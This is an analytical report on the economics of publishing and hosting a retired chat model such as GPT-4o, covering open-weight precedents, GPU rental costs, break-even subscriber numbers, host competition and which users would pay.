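OpenAI released a new model rather than an older one when it wanted to offer open weights. In spring 2025 it asked developers, researchers and the public how to make the planned model "as useful as possible", according to PYMNTS's *Meta Adds ‘Multimodal’ Models to Its Llama AI Stable*. OpenAI had not published a language model's weights since GPT-2 in 2019. In July it delayed the release for more safety testing, and in August it published gpt-oss in two sizes.

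OpenAI designed these models to run on other people's machines. The larger one fits on a single processor with 80 gigabytes of memory, and the smaller one can run on a good laptop. Both handle only text, and their training focused on science, mathematics and coding, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Elon Musk’s xAI Open-Sources Grok 2.5*. GPT-4o also handles images and sound, and OpenAI built it to run in data centers that the company controls. OpenAI has never disclosed GPT-4o's size, so an outside host cannot yet work out how many processors the model would need.

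A model's size greatly affects what people do with it after release. Hobbyists can experiment with a model that fits on one machine, and their work attracts other users. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, count hundreds of versions of gpt-oss with the safeguards removed, whereas Hugging Face listed only seven fine-tuned versions of any kind for the larger Grok 2.5.

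gpt-oss made sense as a product for OpenAI because the company could offer businesses a model to run themselves and still keep the weights of the models behind ChatGPT private. It does not replace GPT-4o for people who miss it, because it lacks that model's manner and its place in their routines. Although gpt-oss was designed for release, Google Cloud decided within a year to stop hosting the smaller version.

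### How far the precedents apply to GPT-4o

| Model | Published | Age when published | Contents | Can a host sell access? | Commercial hosts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| miqu | Jan 2024 (leak) | Some months | Compressed copy of a finished model | No | No lawful host |
| Grok-1 | Mar 2024 | 4 months | Base model only | Yes | Unclear |
| gpt-oss | Aug 2025 | New | Two finished models | Yes | Several; Google Cloud later dropped the smaller model |
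| Grok 2.5 | Aug 2025 | About a year | Finished model | Yes, but the licence is revocable | None on Hugging Face's list |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | Oct 2026 | 10 weeks | Finished model with extra safety training | Yes; larger hosts need an agreement | Five on the day after release |

None of these releases combined a finished chat model, a secure right to sell access and a large group of people attached to that particular model. GPT-4o under Apache 2.0, as the opensource4o coalition requests, would be the first. Grok 2.5 is the closest precedent because it was a finished model that its developer had replaced. It attracted no listed hosts, but that does not settle whether GPT-4o would. Only 92 people asked Hugging Face for a Grok 2.5 host, while nearly 24,000 signed the petition to keep GPT-4o available. Neither group has promised to pay anything, and the petition had far more publicity. Still, a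 host could find potential customers for GPT-4o much more easily than for Grok 2.5.

The precedents are more useful for judging how GPT-4o would do with everyone else. A host compares a newly published model with the others it could run on the same processors. Muse Spark 1.2 did well in that comparison at ten weeks old, and Grok 2.5 apparently did badly at about a year. The original GPT-4o is two and a half years old. Customers who just want good answers at a low price would have many better choices, so a host would depend almost entirely on people who specifically want GPT-4o.

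The timing of a release therefore matters. The campaign is already gaining few new supporters, and a wait like the one for Grok 3 would give more supporters time to settle on an alternative. The licence matters just as much. If OpenAI published GPT-4o on terms like xAI's, hobbyists and researchers could still use it, but a careful host might decide the right to sell access was too easy to lose.

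## What would it cost to host a retired model?

Running a large retired model on its own server would cost a host roughly $19,000 a month at November 2026 prices, not counting staff and safeguards. The bill would be nearly the same if nobody used the model. The cost per answer therefore goes from low to very high as use falls, so a host's prospects depend mostly on how busy it can keep the server.

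### Why an idle model costs as much as a busy one

Language models usually run on graphics processors (GPUs), each with its own fast memory for holding weights. A host usually rents the GPUs by the hour and pays whether or not requests arrive.

The model first processes the whole question at once, which is mostly arithmetic. It then writes the answer one token at a time, and the GPUs must read the weights from memory again for every token. An H100, a widely rented Nvidia GPU, takes about 24 milliseconds to read its full 80 gigabytes of memory, according to *Inference Economics of Language Models* by the research group Epoch AI. It can therefore do this about 42 times a second.

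Hosts save money by batching, which means reading the weights once to produce the next token for many users. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) gives the example of Kimi K2.6, a Chinese open-weight model with a trillion weights, on a rack of 72 GPUs. Compressed to half a byte each, the weights fill 500 gigabytes. For answers of 1,000 tokens, the rack takes about 0.87 seconds to read the weights, regardless of the number of users, and each user adds about half a millisecond. In theory, answering 800 users together takes about 1.3 seconds, less than 50% longer than answering one. Beyond about 870 users, the arithmetic becomes the bottleneck, and larger batches save no more money.

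Real systems are slower than Epoch AI first calculated. When it adjusted its calculation to fit measured test runs, its estimate for a fully loaded rack fell from 640,000 tokens a second to 400,000.

A host can also choose between speed and cost. Erdil (2025) modelled this trade-off for Epoch AI in *Inference economics of language models*. Large batches make each token cheaper but slow down each answer. People chatting with an old model need little more than reading speed, so a host could use large batches, but only if it had enough simultaneous users to fill them.

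Long conversations cost more to host because the GPUs have to keep the earlier text in memory and read it for each new token. Epoch AI estimates that the same chips produce about 40 times fewer output tokens when each request includes 128,000 tokens of earlier text than when it includes 8,000. This could matter for people who used GPT-4o as a companion and want one conversation to continue for months. But an ongoing chat would cost less than this comparison implies, because Epoch AI treats every request as new, while a host can store the processed text between messages.

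Kimi K2.6 is a mixture-of-experts model, like Grok-1, and uses only 32 billion of its trillion weights for each token. With hundreds of users, the GPUs still read nearly all the weights, because different tokens use different parts of the model. This design makes a busy model very cheap to run, but it saves much less for a host with few customers, who still has to rent enough memory for the whole model.

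### The cost of a million tokens

A host can estimate its costs from three numbers: the hourly price of the server, the tokens per second it produces at full load, and its utilisation, the share of that capacity that paying customers use.

**Cost per million tokens = hourly server price × 1,000,000 ÷ (3,600 × tokens per second at full load × utilisation)**

GPU rental prices vary widely. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* lists the median price of an H100 in November 2026 as $3.92 an hour on demand and $3.26 reserved in advance. One low-cost provider, Lium, charged $1.79. Amazon charged $47.757 an hour for prepaid blocks of time on a server with eight H100s, according to IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025, updated October 2026).

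The table uses a server with eight H100s and assumes it produces 2,000 tokens of output a second at full load. Nobody outside OpenAI knows GPT-4o's size, and a different model could be several times faster or slower on the same machine.

| Price basis for eight H100s | Hourly price | Cost per million tokens at full load | At 50% utilisation | At 5% utilisation | Tokens a day to break even at $5 per million | Subscribers to break even at $15 a month |
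|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-cost provider | $14.32 | $1.99 | $3.98 | $40 | 69 million | 700 |
| $2.50 per GPU | $20.00 | $2.78 | $5.56 | $56 | 96 million | 970 |
| Median reserved price | $26.08 | $3.62 | $7.24 | $72 | 125 million | 1,270 |
| Median on-demand price | $31.36 | $4.36 | $8.71 | $87 | 151 million | 1,530 |
| Amazon prepaid block | $47.76 | $6.63 | $13.27 | $133 | 229 million | 2,320 |

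A host planning to run the model for a year would probably reserve its GPUs, so $26.08 is the most useful price. At $5 per million tokens, the host would have to keep the server 72% busy, day and night, to cover the rent. At Amazon's price, the host would lose money even at full load, because the server can produce only 173 million tokens a day.

A faster server lowers the cost per token, but it doesn't change how many tokens the host must sell to pay the rent. At 10,000 tokens a second, the host would still need to sell 125 million a day, though this would be only 14% of the server's capacity. The model's memory needs matter more than the assumed speed, because a model too large for one server would double the rent and the break-even volume.

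The $5 stands for everything the host earns per million tokens of output, including charges for input, which can bring in more money than charges for output. At the prices hosts charged for Muse Spark Open in October, a customer who sent eight tokens of input for every token of output would pay $14.25 per million tokens of output. The host would then break even at about 44 million tokens of output a day. Its actual income would be somewhat lower, because hosts give large discounts on repeated input (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025, *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*).

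These volumes are small for the industry. Fireworks AI, a large host of open-weight models, processes more than 30 trillion tokens a day and charges a flat rate per million tokens, according to Observer's *Lin Qiao’s Fireworks AI Bets on Specialized Models Over General A.I. Hype* (2026). That is about 240,000 times the 125 million in the example, but Fireworks's traffic is spread over many models. The host of a retired model would need all 125 million tokens to come from demand for that one model.

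### Charging by subscription

A monthly subscription suits a little-used model better than a charge per token, because the host's main cost is the same every month and so is each subscriber's payment, however long they chat. At the reserved price, the server costs about $19,000 a month, which 1,270 subscribers paying $15 each would cover. At $20 an hour, it would cost $14,600 a month, which about 970 subscribers would cover.

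One server could probably handle 1,270 subscribers. Epoch AI takes 35 tokens a second as the slowest speed users find acceptable. At that speed, a server producing 2,000 tokens a second could generate answers for 57 people at once, or about 4.5% of subscribers. Many more than 57 could be in conversation at the same time, because users spend most of a chat reading and typing. They might still have to queue on busy evenings.

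Beyond the rent, every $1,500 a month spent on staff, payment fees, legal advice or a filter for harmful content requires another 100 subscribers at $15. With only one server, the service would stop whenever that server failed. Adding a second would raise the number of subscribers needed to about 2,540.

The host also has to decide how long to rent the server for. H100 prices rose in early 2026 even though the chip was more than three years old. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* gives contract prices of $1.45 to $1.95 an hour in October 2025 and $2.10 to $2.70 in April 2026, when on-demand H100s were sold out. A one-year contract protects the host from such increases, but the host must keep paying even if subscribers leave. It could reduce that risk by collecting subscriptions before renting the server.

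### Sharing GPUs with other models

Rarely used models waste most of the capacity that hosts reserve for them. *Aegaeon* (Xiang, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that, of 779 models on Alibaba's cloud service, the least popular 94% received only 1.35% of requests but occupied 17.7% of the GPUs. *C2CServe* (2026) describes a different Alibaba record, in which the typical active model received no requests in 96% of the hours observed. The 5% column in the table therefore shows a realistic risk for a host that gives an unpopular model its own server.

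Even popular services leave a lot of capacity unused, because they need enough for their busiest moments. *ConServe* (2024) estimated that average chat traffic left more than 70% of an H100 idle when the host had sized capacity for the peak.

A host with many models can free an idle model's GPUs for another model to use. *ModelLess* (Shi, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at the Chinese company Ant Group that moves an idle model's weights from GPU memory to the server's ordinary memory, which is slower. A large model spread over eight GPUs resumed in about four seconds, compared with more than four minutes for a full restart. The system charges each service only for the time it occupies GPUs. The researchers calculated from a week of records on 1,100 GPUs that about 38% of GPU time could have gone to other work. They call this an upper bound, partly because it assumes that there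 is always other work to do.

Sleep helps most when a model has long quiet periods, and much less when requests arrive steadily, as they might for an old model with a few users around the world. If requests arrive at random at a rate of λ per second and each takes T seconds, Xiang and colleagues show that the model is in use for a fraction 1 − e^(−λT) of the time. In their data, a typical model received one request every 27 seconds and took about 17 seconds to answer, so it was in use about 47% of the time.

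With those figures, a host would lose heavily on a model that needs a whole server, because it would be paying for a machine that could answer dozens of people at once and using it for one or two. One request every 27 seconds comes to about 3,200 a day. With answers of 800 tokens and a price of $5 per million tokens, the host would earn about $13 a day. Even if it paid the reserved price only while the model was in use, it would owe about $290 a day.

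Xiang and colleagues had GPUs switch between models in the middle of answers, which let one GPU serve up to seven models. In Alibaba's trial, this cut the number of GPUs needed from 1,192 to 213. The largest model in the trial had 72 billion weights, so the savings might not carry over to a model that fills eight GPUs.

A group of enthusiasts who rent one server for one model pay for it even when they aren't using it, whereas a large host can share its servers among many customers. A large host could therefore offer the same model for a fraction of the cost, if it thought the model was worth setting up.

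### Adapting an unfamiliar model

Hosts run models on free programs, and much of the industry builds on one of these, vLLM, according to Nagle and Yue (2025) in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*. If a retired model had an unusual architecture, engineers would have to add that architecture to vLLM, check that the answers match the original's, and tune the result to run quickly.

The cost would depend on how unusual the architecture is and how much code the developer publishes with the weights. If the work cost $100,000, for example, the host would need about 560 more subscribers at $15 a month to recover it within a year. Poor tuning would also slow the server and leave less capacity to sell. In Epoch AI's comparison, measured test runs were on average five times slower than the theoretical predictions, although the gap was smaller for the fastest systems.

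Automation is probably making this work cheaper. *Polymorphic Inference* describes how Together AI, another host of open-weight models, uses AI agents to keep its inference software tuned as models, traffic and chips change. A developer that wanted hosts for its retired model could help even more by publishing working inference code, since its engineers already know the architecture.

### Why competition pushes the price down

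Once a model's weights are public under a permissive licence, any company with suitable machines can sell access to it. Nagle and Yue found 16 hosts offering the open-weight model DeepSeek-V3 on OpenRouter, while only OpenAI and Microsoft offered GPT-5. Between May and September 2025, the average price of open models, weighted by use, was about a sixth that of proprietary ones. Demirer and colleagues counted 27 hosts on the market in early 2025 and 90 by the end of the year. Some models had more than 20 competing hosts.

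None of these hosts has to recover the cost of training the model, and they all sell roughly the same thing, so a host can profit only to the extent that its costs are lower than its competitors'. *Learning the Cost of Reliable Inference* (2026) analyses a proposed auction in which hosts bid for customers' requests. The cheapest host of adequate quality wins the work, and its profit per request tends towards the difference between its own cost and that of the next cheapest, so hosts with identical costs would make no profit. In the paper's experiments, the margin ranged from 10% to 71%.

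*You Cannot Pick a Provider From the Price List* (2026) found that, in the existing market, some hosts charged up to 8.8 times as much as others for the same model. The more expensive hosts tended to be faster but were no more accurate, and on hard tasks some hosts did much worse than others running the same model. People who want their old chatbot back might pay extra for a faithful copy, but they couldn't identify one from its price.

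Some hosts earn healthy margins. The research firm Sacra estimates that Together AI keeps about 45% of its revenue after the direct costs of providing its services. However, only 30% to 40% of its revenue comes from selling model access by the token, and most of the rest comes from renting out GPUs. Newcomer's *Booming AI Revenues Boost Inference Startups to Decacorn Status* reports that investors had long worried about hosts' margins, because several lease their GPUs and offer products so similar that customers can easily switch to the cheapest host.

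Hosts can stay in business at prices close to cost when demand is large, but for a retired model with few users, such prices could leave no host with enough income. Suppose customers want 150 million tokens a day and pay $5 per million, or $750 a day in total. One host with a reserved server costing $626 a day makes a profit of $124. If a second host enters with the same costs and takes half the customers, each takes in $375 and loses $251 a day. Both also have a reason to cut their prices, because generating another answer costs almost nothing extra on a rented server with spare capacity. Lower prices would be unlikely to attract enough new use to cover their losses. Demirer and colleagues estimate that when one host cuts its price for a model by 10%, its use rises by only slightly more than 10%, so its income barely changes.

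The cost of adapting the model makes this worse. The first host would pay for that work, and if it published its changes to the public software, its rivals could use them for free. Each host might therefore prefer to wait for another to go first. A small market may still end up with a single host because no one else thinks it worth entering, but that host couldn't raise its price much without attracting a competitor.

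### What an exclusive licence would change

A developer could instead allow only one host to sell access. That host could charge enough to cover a partly idle server and recover what it spent on adaptation. At 60 million tokens a day, for instance, it would need to charge about $10.40 per million to cover the server's rent at the reserved rate. Customers with no attachment to the model would go elsewhere, but the people who most want it back might accept the price.

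If the developer gave the weights only to that host, researchers would not get them, and customers would again depend on one company, which could raise its price or shut the service down. As a compromise, the developer could publish the weights under a non-commercial licence and sell the commercial rights to one host. Researchers and hobbyists could then run the model themselves while the host kept its paying customers. The opensource4o coalition has asked for an Apache 2.0 licence, which would rule this out because it allows anyone to use the weights commercially.

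Free competition would be better for users of a popular model because it would give them lower prices and a choice of hosts. If a model has barely enough demand to fill a server, an exclusive commercial licence might be the only way to persuade anybody to offer it.

### Is it expensive for developers to keep old models?

Anthropic and Anima Labs disagree about why old models cost money. Anthropic writes in *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* that it would ideally keep every model available, but that the cost "scales roughly linearly with each model we serve". Tessera and Janus, of Anima Labs, reply that computing costs rise and fall with demand, and they attribute most of the expense to software maintenance. They add that an old model takes up a smaller share of a developer's machines as its users leave, so retiring it frees less and less capacity.

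The formula supports Tessera and Janus as long as a model has enough users to need many servers. If half the users of a model on 100 servers leave, the developer can move about 50 servers to other work, and its cost per token hardly changes. But the developer must keep at least one complete copy of the weights in GPU memory for the model to be ready to respond. Once only one copy remains, each user who leaves makes the server less busy and raises the cost per token.

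Anthropic's description fits that minimum. One server of eight H100s costs about $228,000 a year at the reserved price, so ten little-used models would cost about $2.3 million a year and twenty about $4.6 million. A real service would need spare machines and perhaps copies in several regions, and a large model might need more than one server per copy. The total would still rise roughly in proportion to the number of models.

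But the total would be small for a company of Anthropic's size. Newcomer reported in May 2026 that Anthropic had raised $65 billion in its latest funding round. Even if each old model cost ten times the estimate, the rent alone would be a weak reason to retire one that people valued. Anthropic kept Claude Opus 3 available after retiring it.

Rent understates the cost when the developer needs the same GPUs for newer models. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that demand for tokens was growing roughly tenfold a year and the capacity to produce them 3.4-fold. This gives a developer good reason to limit how many machines an old model occupies, but not to remove the last one or two.

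The formula omits upkeep. Engineers have to keep the model working as chips and software change, and to update its safeguards. Neither side has published figures for upkeep, so Tessera and Janus may be right that it costs more than the computing, but nobody outside the companies can check. Anthropic partly agrees with them, since it blames "cost and complexity". In a survey of 1,411 developers for Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), 27% named high computing costs as a challenge in using open models and 24% named maintenance and updates. The respondents were mostly using other companies' models, but the result suggests that upkeep is a substantial burden for people who run models too.

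Tessera and Janus also propose lowering the limits on how much inactive customers may use an old model, so that the developer doesn't have to keep machines ready for requests those customers never send. This would save capacity above the minimum, while putting the model to sleep between requests would reduce the minimum itself. Ant Group's results suggest that users with a little patience would hardly notice the delay.

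A single server is a negligible expense for a developer like Anthropic, but it could be the largest expense of a small independent company whose only product is one retired model.

### Renting a server for private use

Anyone with the weights could also rent a server and run the model without a commercial host. This would suit researchers, because they can prepare thousands of questions in advance and keep the server in constant use. At 2,000 tokens a second, producing 100 million tokens would take about 14 hours and cost roughly $440 at the median on-demand price. Researchers who can tolerate interruptions could pay less. Sarı found that interruptible time on GPUs of the H100's generation cost about 46% less than on-demand time from the same provider.

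Hosting is unreasonably expensive for one person who wants to chat. An hour a day on the same server would cost about $950 a month, and each session would start with a wait while the weights loaded. Fifty people sharing the server for the same two hours every evening would each pay about $38 a month. They would have to find a free server every time, though, and Sarı could confirm H100 availability in only 30% of listings in early November.

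Some providers rent only complete servers. Hyperbolic's *How Much Does an NVIDIA H200 Cost in 2026?* lists one from CoreWeave with eight H200s, a version of the H100 with more memory, at $50.44 an hour. A customer whose model needed only two of those GPUs would have to pay for all eight.

Buying a server makes sense only for a group that expects to use it for years. IntuitionLabs gives a price of $250,000 to $320,000 for a server with eight H100s. That equals 13 to 17 months of rent at the reserved price, and it doesn't include electricity, cooling or repairs. If interest in the old model faded, the owners could run something else on the server or sell it.

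### Running the model at home

Home users who already own the equipment can ignore utilisation, because a gaming computer that sits idle costs them nothing extra. Their main limit is whether the model fits in memory. A model with 70 billion weights, compressed to four bits each, takes up 35 gigabytes. Two high-end gaming GPUs with 32 gigabytes each could hold it, with room left for a long conversation. Almost no home users have the eight-GPU set-up used for Grok 2.5.

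Home users could also run a mixture-of-experts model on a workstation that holds all the weights in ordinary memory, because serving one person requires reading only a small part of them for each token. For Kimi K2.6 at half a byte per weight, that part is about 16 gigabytes, so a workstation whose memory delivers 200 gigabytes a second could generate at most 12 tokens a second. Epoch AI notes that 10 tokens a second was once the usual standard for a chatbot, because it roughly matches reading speed. The workstation would need more than 500 gigabytes of memory, so this option suits a dedicated hobbyist more than most people who miss an old chatbot.

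If GPT-4o were small enough to run on two gaming GPUs, its supporters could run it themselves for years, and some would probably set it up for friends. If it needed a full server, nearly all of them would depend on someone else to rent one and find enough people to share the bill.

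## Would enough customers pay for an old model?

It would be hard to find enough paying customers for most retired models, because newer open-weight models are usually better and cheaper. GPT-4o probably has enough devoted users to pay for a server or two. Some businesses and researchers also want specific old models, but researchers need them only briefly, and most businesses would have moved to something else before the weights came out.

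### How many people still chose GPT-4o?

OpenAI said in January 2026 that 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. ARY News' *OpenAI officially retires GPT-4o and legacy models* (2026) estimates that this is about 800,000 people, which is 0.1% of the 800 million weekly users in a 2025 OpenAI report. ARY News attributes the estimate to OpenAI, but OpenAI's announcement gives only the percentage.

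The estimate applies a daily share to a weekly count. If OpenAI meant 0.1% of the people who opened ChatGPT on a given day, and half the weekly users did so, about 400,000 people used GPT-4o each day. But its weekly users must have outnumbered its daily ones, because people who used it only once or twice a week would not be counted on most days. A few hundred thousand regular users is a reasonable guess, and a million is possible.

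OpenAI's decisions probably lowered the percentage of users who chose GPT-4o. A newer model was the default, and OpenAI had brought GPT-4o back only for paying subscribers, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026). If one user in twenty paid, for example, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those who could choose GPT-4o.

This is a fair criticism of OpenAI's use of the figure as evidence that hardly anyone wanted GPT-4o. The criticism matters less to a host, because a host's customers would also have to pay. The people OpenAI counted were already paying for a subscription that included GPT-4o, although that subscription also included newer models and many other features.

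At $15 a month, 1,270 subscribers would cover the rent of one server. That is about one in 630 of the 800,000 people in ARY News' figure, or one in 19 of those who signed the petition to keep the model available.

### Would they keep paying?

A host also has to keep its subscribers for a year, and most users of language models move on quickly. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) used records of more than 100 trillion tokens that passed through OpenRouter to track how many of each model's users stayed active, grouped by the month they started. Even among the most loyal groups, such as people who started using Gemini 2.5 Pro in June 2025, only about 40% were active in the fifth month.

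If a GPT-4o host lost subscribers at that rate and then kept all the rest, it would need to start with about 3,200 to have 1,270 left after a year. If it kept losing them at the same monthly rate, it would need to start with about 11,500. Even that is only 1.4% of 800,000. The comparison is imperfect because OpenRouter's customers are mostly developers who pay by the token. People attached to a chatbot's manner may be more loyal, but they have had since February to get used to something else.

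New customers would probably not replace those who left. Aubakirova and colleagues found that people who started using GPT-4o mini at its launch in July 2024 stayed unusually long, while every later group left quickly. But they also found that some DeepSeek users returned after a break, presumably because the alternatives suited them less well. Anyone hosting GPT-4o would need many more people to return like this.

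Demand for conversation with a particular character is large. Roleplay, a category that includes interactive fiction, character chat and adult content, accounted for about 52% of the tokens that open-weight models processed on OpenRouter. This share is an estimate based on a sample of about 0.25% of requests, which Google software sorted into categories. Demirer and colleagues found that roleplay users mostly choose models that score well below the best on tests. An old model could therefore compete for these users on style.

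But they don't pay much. Aubakirova and colleagues place roleplay below the median price of $0.73 per million tokens, counting input and output together. For a customer who sends eight input tokens for each output token, that median comes to $6.57 per million output tokens. A busy host could cover its costs at somewhat less than that, but a host with a mostly idle server would have to rely on subscribers strongly attached to its model.

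### Businesses that depend on one version

Demirer and colleagues found in records from Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, that more than half of firms used only one model in a given month. Most of the others sent over 90% of their traffic to one model. A firm that has tested its instructions and safety checks on one model has to repeat much of that work when it switches.

In 2025, some OpenRouter customers were still paying an average of $34 per million tokens for the original GPT-4, although newer models did better for less than a dollar. This gives a rough idea of how much customers will pay to keep a model they depend on. Aubakirova and colleagues suggest that customers reserved GPT-4 for their most demanding tasks, but inertia seems a more likely reason to keep using a model from 2023.

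Customers bought about 3.4 billion tokens of GPT-4 for roughly $115,000 over about a year, if Aubakirova and colleagues measured use in millions of tokens. They report each model's use as a logarithm without stating the unit, but millions of tokens fits their other totals. That revenue would cover only half the annual rent of one eight-GPU server. Total demand for GPT-4 must have been higher, because most businesses buy directly from OpenAI or Microsoft, but an outside host would have to win those customers over.

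A business also won't pay more to keep an old model than it would cost to switch. If moving to a newer model would cost $60,000, renting its own server for the old one at $19,000 a month makes sense for about three months. Paying a shared host by the token could make sense for much longer, but only if that host were available before the developer's shutdown date. If OpenAI published GPT-4o's weights after the last API versions shut down in January, businesses would already have had to move.

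Large companies may also be reluctant to rely on a small host. In a survey for Mozilla, 73% of developers at large companies who used closed models had put them into production, compared with 57% for open models, according to @IT's *中国製AIが上位を占有、米国製AIに3倍差 Mozillaレポートが明かす「オープンモデル」の現在地* (2026). Developers who had given up on open models were more likely than those still using them to complain of weak performance, difficult integration and maintenance. A retired model would perform poorly, and nobody would be improving it.

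### Was Claude 3.5 Sonnet still popular when it was retired?

Tessera and Janus claim that Claude 3.5 Sonnet was still used more than many newer models on OpenRouter when Anthropic retired it, but they give no figure. Neither of the large studies of OpenRouter reports one for that time. Someone could check the claim using the Internet Archive's old copies of OpenRouter's pages, which Demirer and colleagues used for their own data.

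A model could get more use than "many newer models", even hundreds of them, and still have a tiny share of the market. OpenRouter offered more than 300 models in 2025, and most of them had little traffic. By Aubakirova and colleagues' figures, customers used Claude 3.7 Sonnet about 9,000 times as much as Qwen 2 7B, a small open-weight model.

But even a tiny share of OpenRouter's traffic could be enough for one host. The average request on OpenRouter in late 2025 had about 6,000 tokens of input and 400 of output. At the prices hosts charge for Muse Spark Open, roughly 3 billion tokens a week in that ratio would pay for an eight-GPU server. Tech.eu's *Open AI closes the gap as Europe bets on sovereignty and infrastructure* (2026) reports figures that imply OpenRouter carried about 5 trillion tokens a week at the time, so the host would have needed only about 0.06% of them. If Tessera and Janus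 are even roughly right, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had at least that share.

A host that took over Claude 3.5 Sonnet might not have kept its traffic for long. Demirer and colleagues tracked use around the launch of each new model and found that new Sonnets took customers mainly from older Sonnets. Programmers, who make up most of Claude's users on OpenRouter, moved from Claude 3.5 to 3.7, then to 4 and 4.5, soon after each release. Something else in the same weeks could have caused these shifts, but the pattern repeated. Some of the traffic to Claude 3.5 Sonnet at the end probably came from software that nobody had updated yet, and the host would have lost much of this traffic as developers changed their settings.

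### Researchers

Researchers may have the best reasons to want an exact old model, but they would be poor customers for a host that runs a server around the clock. Wu's study of the GPT-4o protest used a language model to sort about 62,000 posts. If each answer took 200 tokens, one eight-GPU server could finish the job in under two hours. A host charging $5 per million tokens would need about ten such studies every day to cover the server's rent.

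OpenRouter's records support the same conclusion. Aubakirova and colleagues put academic work among the uses with high prices and low volume. Researchers will pay for the right model, but they don't buy many tokens. If they had the weights, they could rent a machine for an afternoon instead of paying a host.

### Buyers who want the cheapest adequate model

Buyers with no attachment to a model compare its quality and price with everything else on sale, and by the time a model is retired, they can usually find better value elsewhere. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into a single score. Developers usually keep a major model available for 12 to 30 months, so open-weight models have plenty of time to catch up with it before it is retired.

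| Retired model | Score | Open-weight model that reached it | Score | Time between the open model's release and the retirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (November 2024 version) | 129 | gpt-oss-120b | 141 | 17 months |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 145 | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 146 | 8 months |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 147 | Kimi K2.5 | 148 | 10 months |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 147 | Kimi K2.5 | 148 | 10 months |
| GPT-5 | 150 | Kimi K2.6 | 152 | 8 months |

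The scores are uncertain by several points, so most of these pairs are effectively tied. But GPT-4o is clearly behind, scoring more than 11 points below gpt-oss-120b, the larger gpt-oss model, which needs only one GPU. For comparison, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 are about 8 points apart.

Other measurements of the gap give similar results. Hugging Face's autumn report found that leading open models took two to five months to match closed ones on some tests, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI，性能落后闭源模型2至5个月* (2026). The gap is wider in some fields, such as cybersecurity, where Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at six to seven months. Public tests may also understate the gap if developers tune open models to those tests. But even if the average gap were really eight months, open models would usually catch up with a proprietary model before it was retired.

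Newer open models are also cheap. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) lists OpenRouter's prices for 19 June. The Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 cost $1.20 per million input tokens and $4.10 per million output tokens, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 cost $5 and $30. Later in the year, GLM-5.2 beat Claude Fable 5 on a web page design test at less than a tenth of the output price. In the last section's example, a company hosting an old model would spend $3.62 per million output tokens on rent alone, even with its server full. It could hardly undercut GLM-5.2, which is a much stronger model.

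The price of old capabilities has fallen especially fast. Mozilla found that the cheapest model of GPT-4's class cost about a sixtieth as much in September 2026 as a model of that class had 45 months earlier. Demirer and colleagues report that the lowest input price for a given level of test score fell by a factor of a thousand in two years. Either way, a host can't charge strangers much for GPT-4o's abilities. Prices sometimes rise. DeepSeek more than doubled its output prices in August 2026, but prices would have to rise much more than that for an old model to become competitive.

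### Why do buyers ignore cheaper models?

Price and test scores don't fully explain why buyers chose closed models in 2025. Nagle and Yue compared prices, test scores and use on OpenRouter. According to MIT Sloan's summary, open models reached about 90% of closed models' performance at release and cost 87% less to run. Yet closed models had about 80% of use and 96% of revenue, according to the Linux Foundation's *Revealing the Hidden Economics of Open Models in the AI Era*. Nagle and Yue suggest that buyers may find it costly to switch, trust familiar brands or not know about the alternatives. Demirer and colleagues add that tests may miss real differences in quality.

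Buyers have since become much more willing to use open models. The investor Tunguz reported in June 2026 that open models processed 69% of the OpenRouter tokens he could classify. Mozilla found that by August, eight of the ten models with the most tokens were open-weight. OpenRouter is popular with developers who like to compare models, so the wider market may have changed less.

Habit and brand loyalty would keep only some customers with a retired model. They can keep a customer on GPT-4o while OpenAI sells it, but once OpenAI shuts it down, staying means finding a new supplier and signing a new contract. A company that chose GPT-4o because it trusted OpenAI's support would not get that support from an outside host. The customers who follow GPT-4o to a new host will mostly be those who care about the model itself.

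Cutting the price would not bring in many other customers. Across all the models on OpenRouter, Aubakirova and colleagues found that models priced 10% lower had only 0.5% to 0.7% more use. Better models tend to cost more, so this correlation probably understates the effect of price. Demirer and colleagues handled that problem by comparing hosts of the same open model on the same day, using 32,539 daily records. They estimated that a host's use rises about as fast as its price falls. That may partly reflect OpenRouter's software, which often sends requests to cheaper hosts automatically.

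Together, the two results imply that an old model's host would be unable to win many users of other models through its prices, but could easily lose its own customers to another host of the same model.

### How long do hosts keep older open models?

Companies that sell access to open-weight models also retire them, sometimes faster than developers retire their own. Cloudflare's *Planned model deprecations on Workers AI* lists models that the company removed on 30 May 2026 to make room for newer ones. One of them, Kimi K2.5, was four months old, and its successor, Kimi K2.6, had been out for less than six weeks. Cloudflare redirected K2.5 requests to K2.6, which cost more, so customers who wanted to stay on K2.5 had to find another host.

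| Host | Model | Released | Removed | Age at removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloudflare | Kimi K2.5 | 27 Jan 2026 | 30 May 2026 | 4 months |
| Google Cloud | GLM-5 | 11 Feb 2026 | 21 Oct 2026 | 8 months |
| | GLM-4.7 | 22 Dec 2025 | 21 Oct 2026 | 10 months |
| | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1 Dec 2025 | 21 Oct 2026 | 11 months |
| | DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025 version) | 28 May 2025 | 21 Oct 2026 | 17 months |

These ages are the longest that each host could have offered the model, since the host may have added it some time after release. GLM-5 was five months old when Google Cloud gave notice in July. These models were respected and had permissive licences. A proprietary model whose weights were released a year or two after launch would reach hosts at an age when they are removing other models.

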